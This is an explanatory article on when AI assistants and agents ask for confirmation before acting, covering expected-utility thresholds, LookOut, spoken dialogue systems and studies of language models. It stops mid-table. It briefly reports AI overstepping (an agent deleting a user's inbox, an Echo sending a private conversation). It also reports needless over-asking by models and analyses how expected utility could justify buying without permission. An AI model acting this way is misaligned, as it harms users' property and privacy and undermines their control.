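# When an AI assistant should ask before it acts: confirmation thresholds and checks scaled to risk

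## Why software asks before it acts, and what asking costs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out actions for a user, such as sending, buying or deleting, rather than only answering questions. It has to infer the user's intent from a request that usually leaves something out. The inference can be wrong, and some errors do far more harm than others. Designers therefore have to decide how sure an agent must be to act without asking. A recurring principle in work on this problem since the early 1990s is that the more damage a wrong action would do, the more certain the agent should be before taking it.

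Suppose an assistant has access to a woman's email and credit card. She tells it to archive the message from the travel agency, but her inbox holds two. Later she tells it to book the Friday flight to Lisbon, and she might mean this Friday or the next. The only fare left is a nonrefundable $400. In both cases the assistant's confidence, meaning its estimate of the probability that it has understood her, is 90 percent.

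The assistant has the same one-in-ten chance of being wrong in both cases, but a mistake with the ticket does more harm. If it archives the wrong message, she needs perhaps ten seconds to move it back, so over many such requests she loses an average of one second per request. A question that takes five seconds to read and answer would waste more time than it saved. For the ticket, the average loss is a tenth of $400, or $40 per request, so the same five-second question is worth asking.

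This arithmetic holds only under two conditions. First, the assistant must be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of cases in which it turns out to be right. An assistant that reported 90 percent confidence but was right only 70 percent of the time would lose her $120 a ticket. Second, she must notice mistakes. Archiving is reversible, meaning that a user can easily undo its effects, but if the message held a payment deadline and she never notices it is gone, she pays a late fee instead of losing ten seconds. Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide from the Windows 7 period, makes the same point about undo in general, that it is not enough if users do not realise something has gone wrong.

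A threshold is the confidence level above which a system switches from one response to another, such as from asking to acting. The assistant needs a low threshold for archiving and a high one for the ticket.

### Four possible mistakes

An assistant that can act, ask or hold back can go wrong in four ways. It can act wrongly, such as by buying a seat for the wrong Friday. It can fail to act, and lose the last seat while it waits for an instruction the woman thinks she has already given. It can ask needlessly, such as when the inbox holds only one message from the agency. And it can fail to ask when she is available and her answer would change what it does.

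Failing to ask overlaps with the first two, since she still ends up with a wrong purchase or a missed one. It needs a separate name because the remedy is different. The assistant may have guessed as well as anyone could from the words it had, in which case its mistake was to guess instead of asking.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out most of this scheme in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper described LookOut, a program that read the email on a user's screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment, depending on how that probability compared with thresholds Horvitz derived from the costs. His design principles took into account the cost of "bothering a user needlessly".

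Developers of current models give them similar instructions. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models keep to their makers' written rules, reproduces a rule from OpenAI that the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. Its examples of hard-to-reverse errors are a financial transaction and a text sent to an ex instead of a spouse. When the stakes are lower, the assistant should generally attempt the task and note what further information would help. Such instructions have not produced the intended behaviour. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that frontier models ranged from asking too much, in 52 percent of sessions, to never asking.

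### Confirmation, clarification and identity checks

A confirmation asks the user to accept or refuse one specific action before the system carries it out, as in "Buy the 9:40 to Lisbon on Friday 12 June for $400, no refund?" A clarification, such as "This Friday or next?", asks for information that helps the system choose between several possible actions. An identity check, such as a fingerprint reading before the payment goes through, establishes who is giving the order, but not whether the assistant understood it.

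Confirmation, clarification and identity checks each leave a gap, though people often treat them as one safeguard. Rejecting a proposed flight rules out only that flight, which is enough when there are two candidates but leaves nineteen when there are twenty. A clarification can settle the date and still leave the assistant free to pick the wrong airport. A fingerprint check can show that the right person is paying, but they may be paying for the wrong flight. Microsoft makes a similar distinction for the Windows prompt that asks whether a program may have administrator rights. It says designers should not use this prompt in place of a confirmation, because the user already has to think about whether they started the task and whether the program is trustworthy.

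Whether a confirmation catches an error depends on where the error arose. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, notes from a course on interface design, separates slips from mistakes in planning. In a slip, the person intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, say by hitting Delete instead of Reply, and a confirmation gives them a second look. It does much less for someone whose plan is wrong. If someone booking a flight to a conference believes it starts on the 13th when it starts on the 6th, the flight date will match her belief and she will accept. Only a message that included the conference's actual date could stop her. A confirmation also can't catch an error that comes after it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, distinguishes misreading a task (a user asks for a tidy desktop and the assistant deletes the files) from understanding the task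 but executing it badly. An agent that shows the user one flight and then, once the user approves, books another has made the second kind of error.

Microsoft recommends few confirmations for ordinary software, because users who have just asked for an action want to proceed unless they asked by mistake. It advises designers to remove a dialog if one response is likely "say 98 percent of the time". Taken alone, that test accounts only for probability, and even a 2 percent chance of wiping a disk is a good reason to ask. Microsoft does make exceptions for security, legal and safety matters, and elsewhere in its guide it approves of confirming risky actions that users cannot easily undo. It prefers undo where that is available. Windows usually doesn't ask before deleting a file, for example, because the file goes to the Recycle Bin.

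When a woman asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon, the agent chooses the flight, fare and seat. Its approval prompt, the message asking permission for its next action, therefore shows her choices she has not yet made, so she has more reason to refuse than someone asked to confirm a deletion after clicking Delete.

### From direct manipulation to agents

When users operated everything themselves, software seldom had to guess what they wanted. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. By the 1990s, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory and others were building interface agents, programs that watched a user's habits and then made suggestions or acted unprompted. Shneiderman and Maes debated the two approaches at two conferences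 in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records the exchange.

Shneiderman's case rested on control, predictability and responsibility. He said that people tend to switch off an automatic system when they cannot foresee what it will do, and he cited cockpits and nuclear control rooms. He also gave an example from the debate itself. A colleague took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera without knowing that it focused on whatever was at the centre of the frame. It focused on the background poster, and almost all the slides were useless. Maes replied that people delegate because they have too much to do, not because their tools are poor. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she would still want someone else to repair it. She regarded agents as a complement to direct manipulation, so she and Shneiderman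 disagreed less than the title suggests.

When someone in the audience asked about medical and cockpit systems, Maes answered that she had chosen applications where an error "is not very costly", because she thought it very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. In one of her group's projects, agents sold second-hand goods for their owners. An owner might tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months to sell it. The minimum price limited how much the owner could lose through the agent's bad judgement. Maes knew that agents would not always have such a limit. Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, quotes a 1995 interview in which she worried about an agent "purchasing something you don't want on your behalf".

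*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) described a mail agent and a calendar agent that computed their confidence from how closely a new situation resembled earlier ones. Above a "tell-me" threshold the agent suggested an action, and above a higher "do-it" threshold it acted without approval and kept a record for the user to inspect. Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action and could put the "do-it" threshold higher for actions that were harder to reverse. The two requests illustrate the same principle, which Horvitz put in a general mathematical form six years later.

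Voice assistants brought the problem into people's homes. Amazon introduced its Echo speakers in 2014 and, as DW reports, owners could order goods through them by speaking. In 2018 an Echo recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to someone in their contact list. According to Amazon's explanation, published in Fortune (2018), the device mistook a word in the background conversation for its name, "Alexa", and then mistook later talk for a request to send a message. It asked "To whom?" and matched more of the talk to a contact. When it asked the couple to confirm the name, it misheard their conversation as "right".

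The Echo asked a clarifying question and requested confirmation, but neither helped. Both answers came through the speech recogniser that had made the original error, so the checks added almost no independent evidence. Requiring a tap on a phone screen would have been better, because background talk cannot produce one. A voice-based identity check would probably not have helped, because the speakers lived there.

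Agents built on language models can do much more from a single request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each user message set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A typical session had about four such turns, so a user who approved every action by hand would answer about forty prompts. Few of those actions would be irreversible, judging by Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which Claude classified almost a million actions by agents of many kinds and rated only 0.8 percent irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and such actions do go wrong. In February 2026, for example, an agent deleted a user's inbox.

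### What a question costs

The standard measure of a question's benefit is the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if the user answers before the decision. A reliable answer is worth up to $40 for the Lisbon ticket and about a second for the archived email. This value depends heavily on whether the user can correct the assistant afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats questions and later corrections as two ways of learning a person's intent. When an action is final, only the question is left, so it is worth more.

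Against this stands the price of asking, which Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, split into parts. Notifying a person costs an interruption, κ. Answering takes the person's time, η. While the question waits, the unfinished task costs w for every period of delay. If the person is available in any given period with probability a, the wait averages 1/a periods, so for a single agent with nothing else to do the expected cost of a question is

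κ + η + w/a.

If a user checks in during one period out of four, an agent that asks a question waits four periods on average for the answer. On an urgent task, this delay can easily matter more than the few seconds the user spends answering. An agent with other work to do in the meantime loses less, which is why Wang and colleagues find that it can be better off asking early. An agent that doesn't ask can also waste work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that takes 30 actions on a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

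A needless question can cause more delay when one person oversees several agents. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one coding agent stops to ask which time zone defines a business day, while another stops to ask whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both questions wait for the same person, so a needless question from either agent also delays the other's work, and neither agent can see that delay from its own task.

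People notice this burden. One participant interviewed for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) said of checking an agent's every step, "I'd rather do it myself." One way to spare the user is an automated check, a separate program or model that allows or blocks an agent's action without asking anyone.

Wang and colleagues assume that every answer the person gives is correct. That simplification is reasonable for a question about time zones, but doubtful for the fortieth approval prompt of the day. People pay less attention to a message when they see it repeatedly, an effect called habituation, so they can spend a few seconds on a prompt and still approve it without reading it.

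## How costs set the confidence threshold

An assistant can calculate how confident it must be to act from how much harm a mistake would do and how much a question would inconvenience the user. Horvitz showed how in 1999, using expected utility, the standard measure in decision theory. A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for the user. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

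### Acting or holding back

Suppose a program notices an email about a meeting. It can open the calendar and fill in an appointment (action A), or leave the user alone (¬A). The user either wants to schedule something (goal G) or does not (¬G). Each of the four combinations has its own utility:

| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) |
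| Program does nothing | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) |

Let p be the probability that the user has the goal, given what the program can observe. The expected utilities are

EU(act) = p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G)

EU(do nothing) = p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G).

Plotted against p, each of these is a straight line. The lines cross at the probability p*, where acting and doing nothing are equally good, and above p* acting is better. Horvitz drew the lines and left the algebra to the reader. Setting the two expressions equal and collecting terms gives

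p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]).

The difference u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) is the harm done by acting when the user did not want it. The difference u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) is the loss from doing nothing when the user did want it. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) labels them c_FP and c_FN, for false positive and false negative, which shortens the formula to p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN). *PRISM* (2026) starts from the same two quantities to decide when an assistant should offer unrequested help.

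The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, as Elkan (2001) pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It is 0.5 if a wrong action is as bad as a missed one, 0.9 if a wrong action is nine times as bad, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad. An assistant can therefore be right to hold back even when the user probably wants the action. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

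High stakes can also lower the threshold. *AI as Design Material*, a university lecture by Mutlu that teaches Horvitz's framework, discusses the Apple Watch's fall detection, which calls 911 after 60 seconds. By the formula, the threshold for calling should be low, although Mutlu describes it as high and gives embarrassment as the harm from a wrong call. If missing a real fall is 99 times as bad as a needless call, the watch should call when the probability of a fall reaches 1 percent, unless it can do something better first, such as asking the wearer.

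### Asking as a third option

Horvitz called the option of asking "dialog" (D), and it needs two more utilities:

EU(ask) = p·u(D,G) + (1 − p)·u(D,¬G).

If the user has the goal, asking is usually a little worse than acting, because the user has to answer before getting what they wanted. If the user does not have the goal, asking is usually much better than acting, because a "no" prevents the mistake. Over some middle range of p, asking can therefore beat both alternatives. The program should start asking at

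p*(inaction to dialog) = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)])

and should act without asking from

p*(dialog to action) = [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)]).

These are the asking threshold and the acting threshold. Suppose both correct responses are worth 1, so u(A,G) = u(¬A,¬G) = 1. A missed appointment is worth u(¬A,G) = 0.4, and an unwanted appointment is worth u(A,¬G) = 0.2. Asking is worth u(D,G) = 0.9 if the user has the goal and u(D,¬G) = 0.8 if not. The asking threshold is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29, and the acting threshold is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 0.86.

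If the program could not ask, it would act once its confidence reached 0.57. Having the option to ask should raise that threshold, because at a confidence of 0.7, for example, asking is better than guessing.

If the wrong action is disastrous, so that u(A,¬G) falls from 0.2 to −10, the acting threshold becomes 10.8 / 10.9, or 0.99. (Horvitz used a scale from zero to one, but shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change the thresholds.) The asking threshold stays at 0.29, because u(A,¬G) does not appear in its formula. At that threshold the program is choosing between asking and staying silent, and neither can cause the disaster as long as a "no" reliably stops the action. Greater danger should therefore make the program ask in some cases where it would have acted, but it gives the program no reason to ask where it would have stayed silent.

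The utility of asking can also fall so low that asking is never the best choice. If both dialog utilities in the original example drop by 0.2, the two thresholds meet at 0.57 and the range for asking disappears. *CATWAY* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to robots that can execute a command, ask about it or refuse it. It states that the threshold for executing must be above the threshold for refusing, and it settles ties in favour of asking.

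### LookOut

LookOut, the scheduling assistant in Horvitz's paper, got p from a text classifier, a linear support vector machine that learned from labelled examples to separate two groups of messages. Horvitz and his colleagues first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half relevant to the user's calendar and half not. It then continued to learn from whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message.

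LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them with their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz noted that anyone who picks a threshold is implicitly assuming some set of utilities, and their ratio can be calculated from the threshold. For example, if a program can't ask and someone sets its threshold for acting at 0.95, they are treating a wrong action as 19 times as bad as a missed one.

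The utilities also varied with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which lowers u(A,¬G) and raises the threshold for acting. It bothers the user less on a large screen, where it covers less of their work, so the threshold falls.

Hurry lowers u(¬A,G), because a rushed user loses more when the program fails to help. In Horvitz's two-option case, that lowers the threshold for acting. With asking as a third option, it lowers the threshold for asking instead. In the worked example, cutting u(¬A,G) from 0.4 to 0.1 moves the asking threshold from 0.29 to 0.20 and leaves the acting threshold at 0.86. The program should act at lower confidence only if hurry also makes answering its question more of a burden. If u(D,G) also falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the acting threshold drops to 0.67.

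A correct offer of help can still come too early. Horvitz's team recorded how long several users spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service. This time increased with message length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used a timing model built from such studies to delay its offers.

When LookOut could not work out a specific day and time, it showed the most relevant week of the calendar and left the rest to the user. This does little harm if it is wrong, so it needs less confidence than filling in an appointment. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends Horvitz's graph to any number of such options. Each option adds a line, and the best option at any probability is the one whose line is highest.

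If the user ignored a question from LookOut, it waited for a time that depended on p, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without acting. That default suits a calendar, but a watch that has detected a fall should act if the wearer doesn't answer.

Horvitz demonstrated LookOut in a Microsoft television commercial in 1998, but according to Mutlu it was a research prototype that never shipped. The 1999 paper reports the timing data but no trial comparing LookOut's thresholds with a simpler rule, so the argument for the method was mathematical.

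### A short form for reliable answers

The rule becomes much simpler if the user always answers correctly and has already asked for something to be done, so that doing nothing is not a serious option. Let c be the cost of asking and L the loss from a wrong action. Acting without asking loses (1 − p)·L on average, while asking always costs c. The assistant should act without asking when (1 − p)·L is less than c, which means when

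p > 1 − c/L.

The formula for the acting threshold gives the same result, since u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G) becomes L − c and u(A,G) − u(D,G) becomes c. If a question costs the user €0.50 worth of time (c) and a wrong action would lose €500 (L), the assistant needs a confidence of 0.999 to act without asking. If the wrong action would lose €1, it needs 0.5. The fraction c/L is the highest risk of error at which the assistant should skip the question, and it becomes ten times smaller with each tenfold increase in the loss.

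For the woman's two messages from the travel agency, a question took five seconds and a wrong guess wasted ten, so the threshold is again 0.5. The better of two guesses always has at least an even chance of being right, so asking never saves time on average. With three messages, asking can save time because the best guess might have a probability of only 0.4.

### The same rule in pattern recognition and medicine

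Decades before email assistants, programs that sorted inputs into classes, such as printed characters into letters, had the same choice: they could name a class or reject the input and leave it for someone else. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for rejecting. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the program should name a class only when its probability exceeds 1 − c. This is the short form with L set to 1.

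*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8. True probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. A system therefore only needs to know reliably which side of the threshold the probability is on. This helps less when the threshold is 0.999, because the assistant then has to tell an error rate of one in a thousand from one in a hundred.

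*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only when the probability estimates are accurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An agent could similarly keep one threshold for calendar entries and another for payments, each adjusted for how far off its estimates tend to be for that kind of task.

In medicine, the action is a treatment and the uncertain fact is whether the patient has the disease. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer defined B as the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H as the harm of treating one who does not. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). This is Horvitz's p* with H in place of c_FP and B in place of c_FN. If a treatment helps patients with the disease nine times as much as it harms those without it, the doctor should give it when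 the probability of disease exceeds 10 percent.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, added diagnostic tests, which correspond to Horvitz's questions. The doctor withholds treatment below a "testing" threshold, treats without testing above a "test-treatment" threshold, and follows the test result in between. They calculated both thresholds from the test's reliability and risks and the treatment's benefits and risks, so their version allowed for wrong answers from the start, unlike the short form.

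Doctors have not used the model much. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to calculated thresholds that look implausibly far from the ones doctors apply. This gap may exist partly because people do not maximise expected utility, but the paper also identifies faults in how people choose the numbers they put into the model, and those faults apply to software too.

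### Setting the costs

A designer setting a confidence threshold can mistakenly count the chance of error twice. The average damage per booking already reflects how often bookings go wrong, so multiplying it by the chance of error understates the risk. At 90 percent confidence, the expected loss on the $400 ticket is $40, but double counting would reduce it to $4. A doctor deciding whether to prevent another blood clot can make the same mistake, because the clot is both the disease and the bad outcome, and its probability can enter the calculation twice.

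Designers may also mistakenly count a missed opportunity twice. In Elkan's bank loan example, a default costs the bank 5 and a repaid loan earns it 1, so the bank should lend when repayment is more than 83 percent likely. If the bank records the 1 as a gain when it accepts a good customer and again as a loss when it turns one away, its threshold drops to 71 percent. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the same starting point, the bank's position before it decides.

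Even a careful designer does not know what an outcome is worth to a particular person. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula, doubling the weight a patient gives to a treatment's harms doubles the threshold. *Models of Attention* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) addresses the same problem in a system that decided whether to interrupt people with messages. The system inferred which of about 15 states of attention a user was in, such as "high-focus solo activity", each with its own cost of interruption. Users adjusted the default costs with sliders. Builders of spoken dialogue systems instead estimated thresholds from recorded conversations.

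*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises confidence thresholds as brittle because designers have to tune them for each task. This is a fair objection to a single number chosen by hand. It is weaker against Horvitz's thresholds, which change with the utilities, although someone still has to supply the utilities.

Grouping everything that might go wrong under ¬G also hides the fact that some errors are worse than others. *CATWAY* divides commands into several classes and gives each its own costs. With those costs, a robot that is 90 percent sure a command is clear should execute it if the other 10 percent is the chance that the command is ambiguous, but should ask if the 10 percent is the chance that the command belongs to the class with the heaviest penalty. Likewise, an assistant that is 90 percent sure of "this Friday" needs to know whether the alternative is a later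 flight or a flight to another city.

### Waiting, unreliable answers and permission

Horvitz's graph treats each decision in isolation, but a program that does nothing now can act later, when it may know more. Tang and colleagues therefore count the chance to intervene later as part of the value of staying silent. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a language model that can hand a problem to a stronger model partway through its work. The best policy in that setting is a threshold that changes from step to step, because one more step may resolve the model's uncertainty without a handover.

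The short form also assumes that the answer is right. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) drops this assumption for a robot that has to diagnose its own failures. Measured in retries, a correct repair costs 1, a wrong repair 10 and a question 3. The figures imply that 15 percent of answers are no help and 5 percent are wrong. Those answers lower the confidence at which the robot should stop asking and act:

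| Cost of a question | Acting threshold if every answer is right | Acting threshold with the robot's unreliable answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 10 | never ask | never ask |

Unreliable answers also raise the asking threshold, and the effect is large for dangerous actions. In the example where a wrong action is worth −10, if one in ten users who do not want the action approve it anyway, u(D,¬G) falls from 0.8 to about −0.3 and the asking threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.72. If users approve prompts without reading them, proposing a dangerous action on a weak guess is itself dangerous. How often users do this has to be measured by experiment.

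A more serious weakness of expected utility is that it can justify acting without permission. Suppose an agent finds a fare that would save the woman $3,600 if she wants the trip and cost her $400 if she does not. The threshold is 400 / 4,000, or 10 percent, so the agent should buy the ticket if it is more than 10 percent confident that she wants the trip, even if she has given no instruction. Adding a fixed penalty for acting without permission would raise the threshold, but a large enough saving would still outweigh the penalty.

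Tang and colleagues make permission a hard limit for this reason. The agent records which actions the user has verifiably authorised and compares expected utilities only among those. It also rules out any action whose chance of causing severe loss exceeds a small fixed limit. An agent that lacks permission to buy may still ask for it.

### Whether language models follow the rule

LookOut calculated its thresholds in ordinary code. Today's agents often get a written instruction to weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of asking, and the language model has to apply it. Researchers have tested this mainly with questions a model may answer or decline, where a wrong answer carries a stated penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty until the best policy was to decline most questions, but the models still answered almost all of them. *Training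 Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* found that models without special training failed even when they only had to choose between acting and holding.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts and asked them to estimate their chance of success. In deciding which contracts to accept, all the models kept quite consistently to a threshold on their own estimates. This is compatible with the previous result, because a threshold that is applied consistently may still be wrong. A model could accept every contract it gives more than a 30 percent chance of success, and keep that threshold even when the penalty for failure goes up tenfold.

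*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews experiments in which models declined more questions as penalties rose, but not by the right amount. In one, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, declined 47 percent of questions when the stated threshold was only 10 percent. In others, an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. Models made better choices when the experimenters split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value.

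These results favour having the model estimate p and a few lines of code compare it with a threshold calculated from the costs. This is not always best, since the same review describes models trained for one particular penalty that beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. But for an agent that both archives emails and buys tickets, the penalty changes with almost every action, and separate code can recalculate the threshold each time.

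## Accept, repeat back, ask or reject: thresholds in spoken dialogue

Speech systems in the early 2000s often misheard people. Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, describes RoomLine, a telephone system for reserving conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. It got 21 percent of words wrong for native English speakers and 42 percent for non-native speakers. After each utterance, such a system had a guess at what the caller had said and a score for how reliable the guess was. Its designers had to decide what it should do when the score was low.

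Under Horvitz's rule, a program could act, ask or do nothing. Spoken dialogue systems added a quick fourth option, repeating the guess in passing. *Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) illustrates all four with a pedestrian who tells a navigation system, "I can see a red building."

| Response | What the system says next | If the user does not react to the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | "Ok, can you see a tree in front of you?" | The guess stands |
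| Repeat back | "Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?" | The guess stands |
| Ask | "A red building?" | The system drops the guess |
| Reject | "What did you say?" | The system has already dropped it |

Designers call repeating back *implicit confirmation* and asking *explicit confirmation*. Implicit confirmation saves a turn of conversation, but it doesn't ask the user to confirm anything. The system treats silence as a yes after an implicit confirmation and as a no after an explicit one.

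### Hand-set bands

Designers usually chose among the four responses by dividing the confidence scale into bands. RoomLine rejected anything that scored below 0.3, asked between 0.3 and 0.5, repeated back between 0.5 and 0.8, and accepted anything higher. Designers mostly picked such thresholds by intuition. Nuance, which sold speech recognition software, set its rejection threshold at 45 out of 100 and strongly advised developers not to change it.

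Fixed bands don't reflect how serious a mistake would be. RoomLine applied the same numbers to a misheard date, which could ruin a booking, and to a misheard request for a whiteboard, which often made no difference. The scores were also a poor guide to accuracy. One caller asked for a room that would hold forty people and had a network connection and a projector. RoomLine identified all three requirements correctly but rejected the utterance because it scored only 0.14. It had understood about 40 percent of the utterances it rejected for low scores.

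In *On the Utility of Decision-Theoretic Hidden Subdialog* (2003), Paek and Horvitz criticised rules of the form "if confidence is below *n* and the system has asked fewer than *m* times, ask again". It was unclear how to choose *n* and *m*. Such systems also treated each utterance as if it were the first. If a user repeated a command on request and the recogniser returned the same result with the same low confidence, the system would ask again, even though getting the same result twice was good evidence that it was correct.

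### Utilities set by users

Tim Paek and Eric Horvitz had by then built DeepListener, which handled spoken replies to LookOut's offers of help with scheduling. It kept a probability for each thing the user might have meant, and for the possibility that the user was speaking to someone else. It carried these probabilities from one turn to the next and chose the action with the highest expected utility.

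In one session, DeepListener first picked up what was probably background talk, and its on-screen character showed a thought cloud to signal this. After the next utterance, its confidence was still too low for it to act, so it asked the user to repeat. The user agreed again in different words, which raised the probability enough for DeepListener to go ahead.

A designer or user set the utilities with sliders. For each question the system might ask and each answer the user might intend, they ranked the possible actions from best to worst and set how far apart they were. Paek and Horvitz compare "Would you like to view the next email message?" with "Would you like a clean install?", asked while someone is reinstalling an operating system. Mishearing the first answer does almost no harm, but mishearing the second is almost irreversible, so the second question needs a much higher threshold. On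 another screen, users could draw how their annoyance grew as the system kept asking. In the published example, the first three requests bother the user little, but frustration rises steeply after that.

Paek and Horvitz's other architecture, Quartet, looked for the source of a misunderstanding before choosing a remedy. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2000) distinguishes four possible failures: the user may not be addressing the system, the system may not have caught the words, it may not have understood them, or the two may not be engaged in the same activity. A prototype receptionist got a badly garbled transcript from a visitor who was looking straight into its camera. It probably hadn't caught the words, so it asked the visitor to repeat them. If the words had been clear but their meaning had been unclear, it would have been better to ask the visitor to confirm its best guess.

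A second prototype moved presentation slides on spoken command. When the lecturer turned to the audience, the system could use the camera to infer that the speech was probably not meant for it, and ignore it. In 2018 an Echo sent a couple's conversation to a contact, the kind of error Quartet was designed to avoid, though the Echo could use only sound.

Both papers demonstrate the method with sample conversations, but neither reports a trial against simpler rules. Skantze objected that the utilities came from users' own judgements. A slider can record how much users expect a mistake to bother them, but not how much trouble mistakes actually cause.

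### Costs from recorded conversations

Dan Bohus and Alexander Rudnicky at Carnegie Mellon used recordings to measure how errors affected the flow of correct information from callers to a travel-planning system (*Modeling the Cost of Misunderstandings in the CMU Communicator Dialog System*, 2001). Skantze summarises the result as showing that wrongly accepting an utterance does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. But Bohus and Rudnicky also reported, as a surprise, that the two kinds of error traded off equally over a wide range of settings, so the exact threshold would hardly have mattered within that range. Both findings can be true if avoiding one false acceptance means putting up with several less harmful false rejections.

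Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, turned to RoomLine, and Bohus's thesis gives the fullest account of the method. For each of 411 conversations, Bohus took the share of turns that the system misunderstood (*m*) and the share from which it got nothing, including the turns it rejected (*n*). He then fitted an equation that predicts whether the caller got the right room:

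log(chance of success / chance of failure) = 3.79 − 11.28*m* − 4.36*n*.

With misunderstandings and turns that yielded nothing each at 10 percent, the equation gives a 90 percent chance of success. Doubling the misunderstandings, which give the system false information, cuts this to 75 percent, while doubling the turns that yielded nothing cuts it only to 86 percent.

In Let's Go! Public, a telephone line for bus times in Pittsburgh, the two errors had almost the same weight (9.29 and 8.17). Bohus suggests this was probably because the system explicitly confirmed every piece of information, so callers caught misunderstandings at once. If so, how much harm an error does depends partly on the checks that follow it, and a designer who removes a later check should raise the threshold for the earlier step. These equations describe correlations, so they are not proof that fewer misunderstandings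 would produce the predicted gain.

Bohus next estimated costs separately for different points in the conversation. RoomLine had 71 dialogue states, too many for the data, so he merged them into three groups:

| RoomLine has just asked | Old rejection threshold | New rejection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| An open question, such as "How may I help you?" | 0.3 | 0 |
| A yes/no question | 0.3 | 0 |
| For a detail, such as the start time | 0.3 | 0.61 |

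A wrong detail could spoil the booking, so the system should require more confidence there. The new threshold of zero for open questions instead compensates for a badly calibrated confidence score. Callers answered these questions at length, and RoomLine gave long utterances low scores even when it had interpreted them correctly, so it had been wrongly rejecting 17 percent of these replies.

Bohus projected that the three thresholds would raise the success rate from 83 to 87 percent, but did not test them with callers. The two thresholds of zero are less certain than the threshold of 0.61, because the estimated harm from wrong information in those groups was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

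### Skantze's four cost functions

Bohus and Rudnicky's method covered only accepting and rejecting. Gabriel Skantze of KTH in Sweden extended the idea to all four responses, using recordings from HIGGINS, a system that guided pedestrians through a simulated city. HIGGINS could not detect users' positions, so it inferred them from users' descriptions of their surroundings. Sixteen native Swedish speakers produced 2,007 utterances.

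To compare the harm of a mistake with the burden of a question, Skantze measured both in syllables, counting those spoken by the user and the system together. In these recordings the total number of syllables predicted users' satisfaction better than any other measure, accounting for 62 percent of the variation.

Let *p* be the probability that the system heard correctly. *M* is the number of extra syllables a misunderstanding adds to the conversation, *R* is the number it takes to regain information the system has thrown away, and *g* is the length of the phrase the system repeats or asks about. With the values Skantze measured, the expected costs are:

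| Response | Expected cost in syllables |
|---|---|
| Accept | (1 − *p*)·*M* |
| Repeat back | *p*·(*g* + 0.1) + (1 − *p*)·(*g* + 1.2 + 0.82*M*) |
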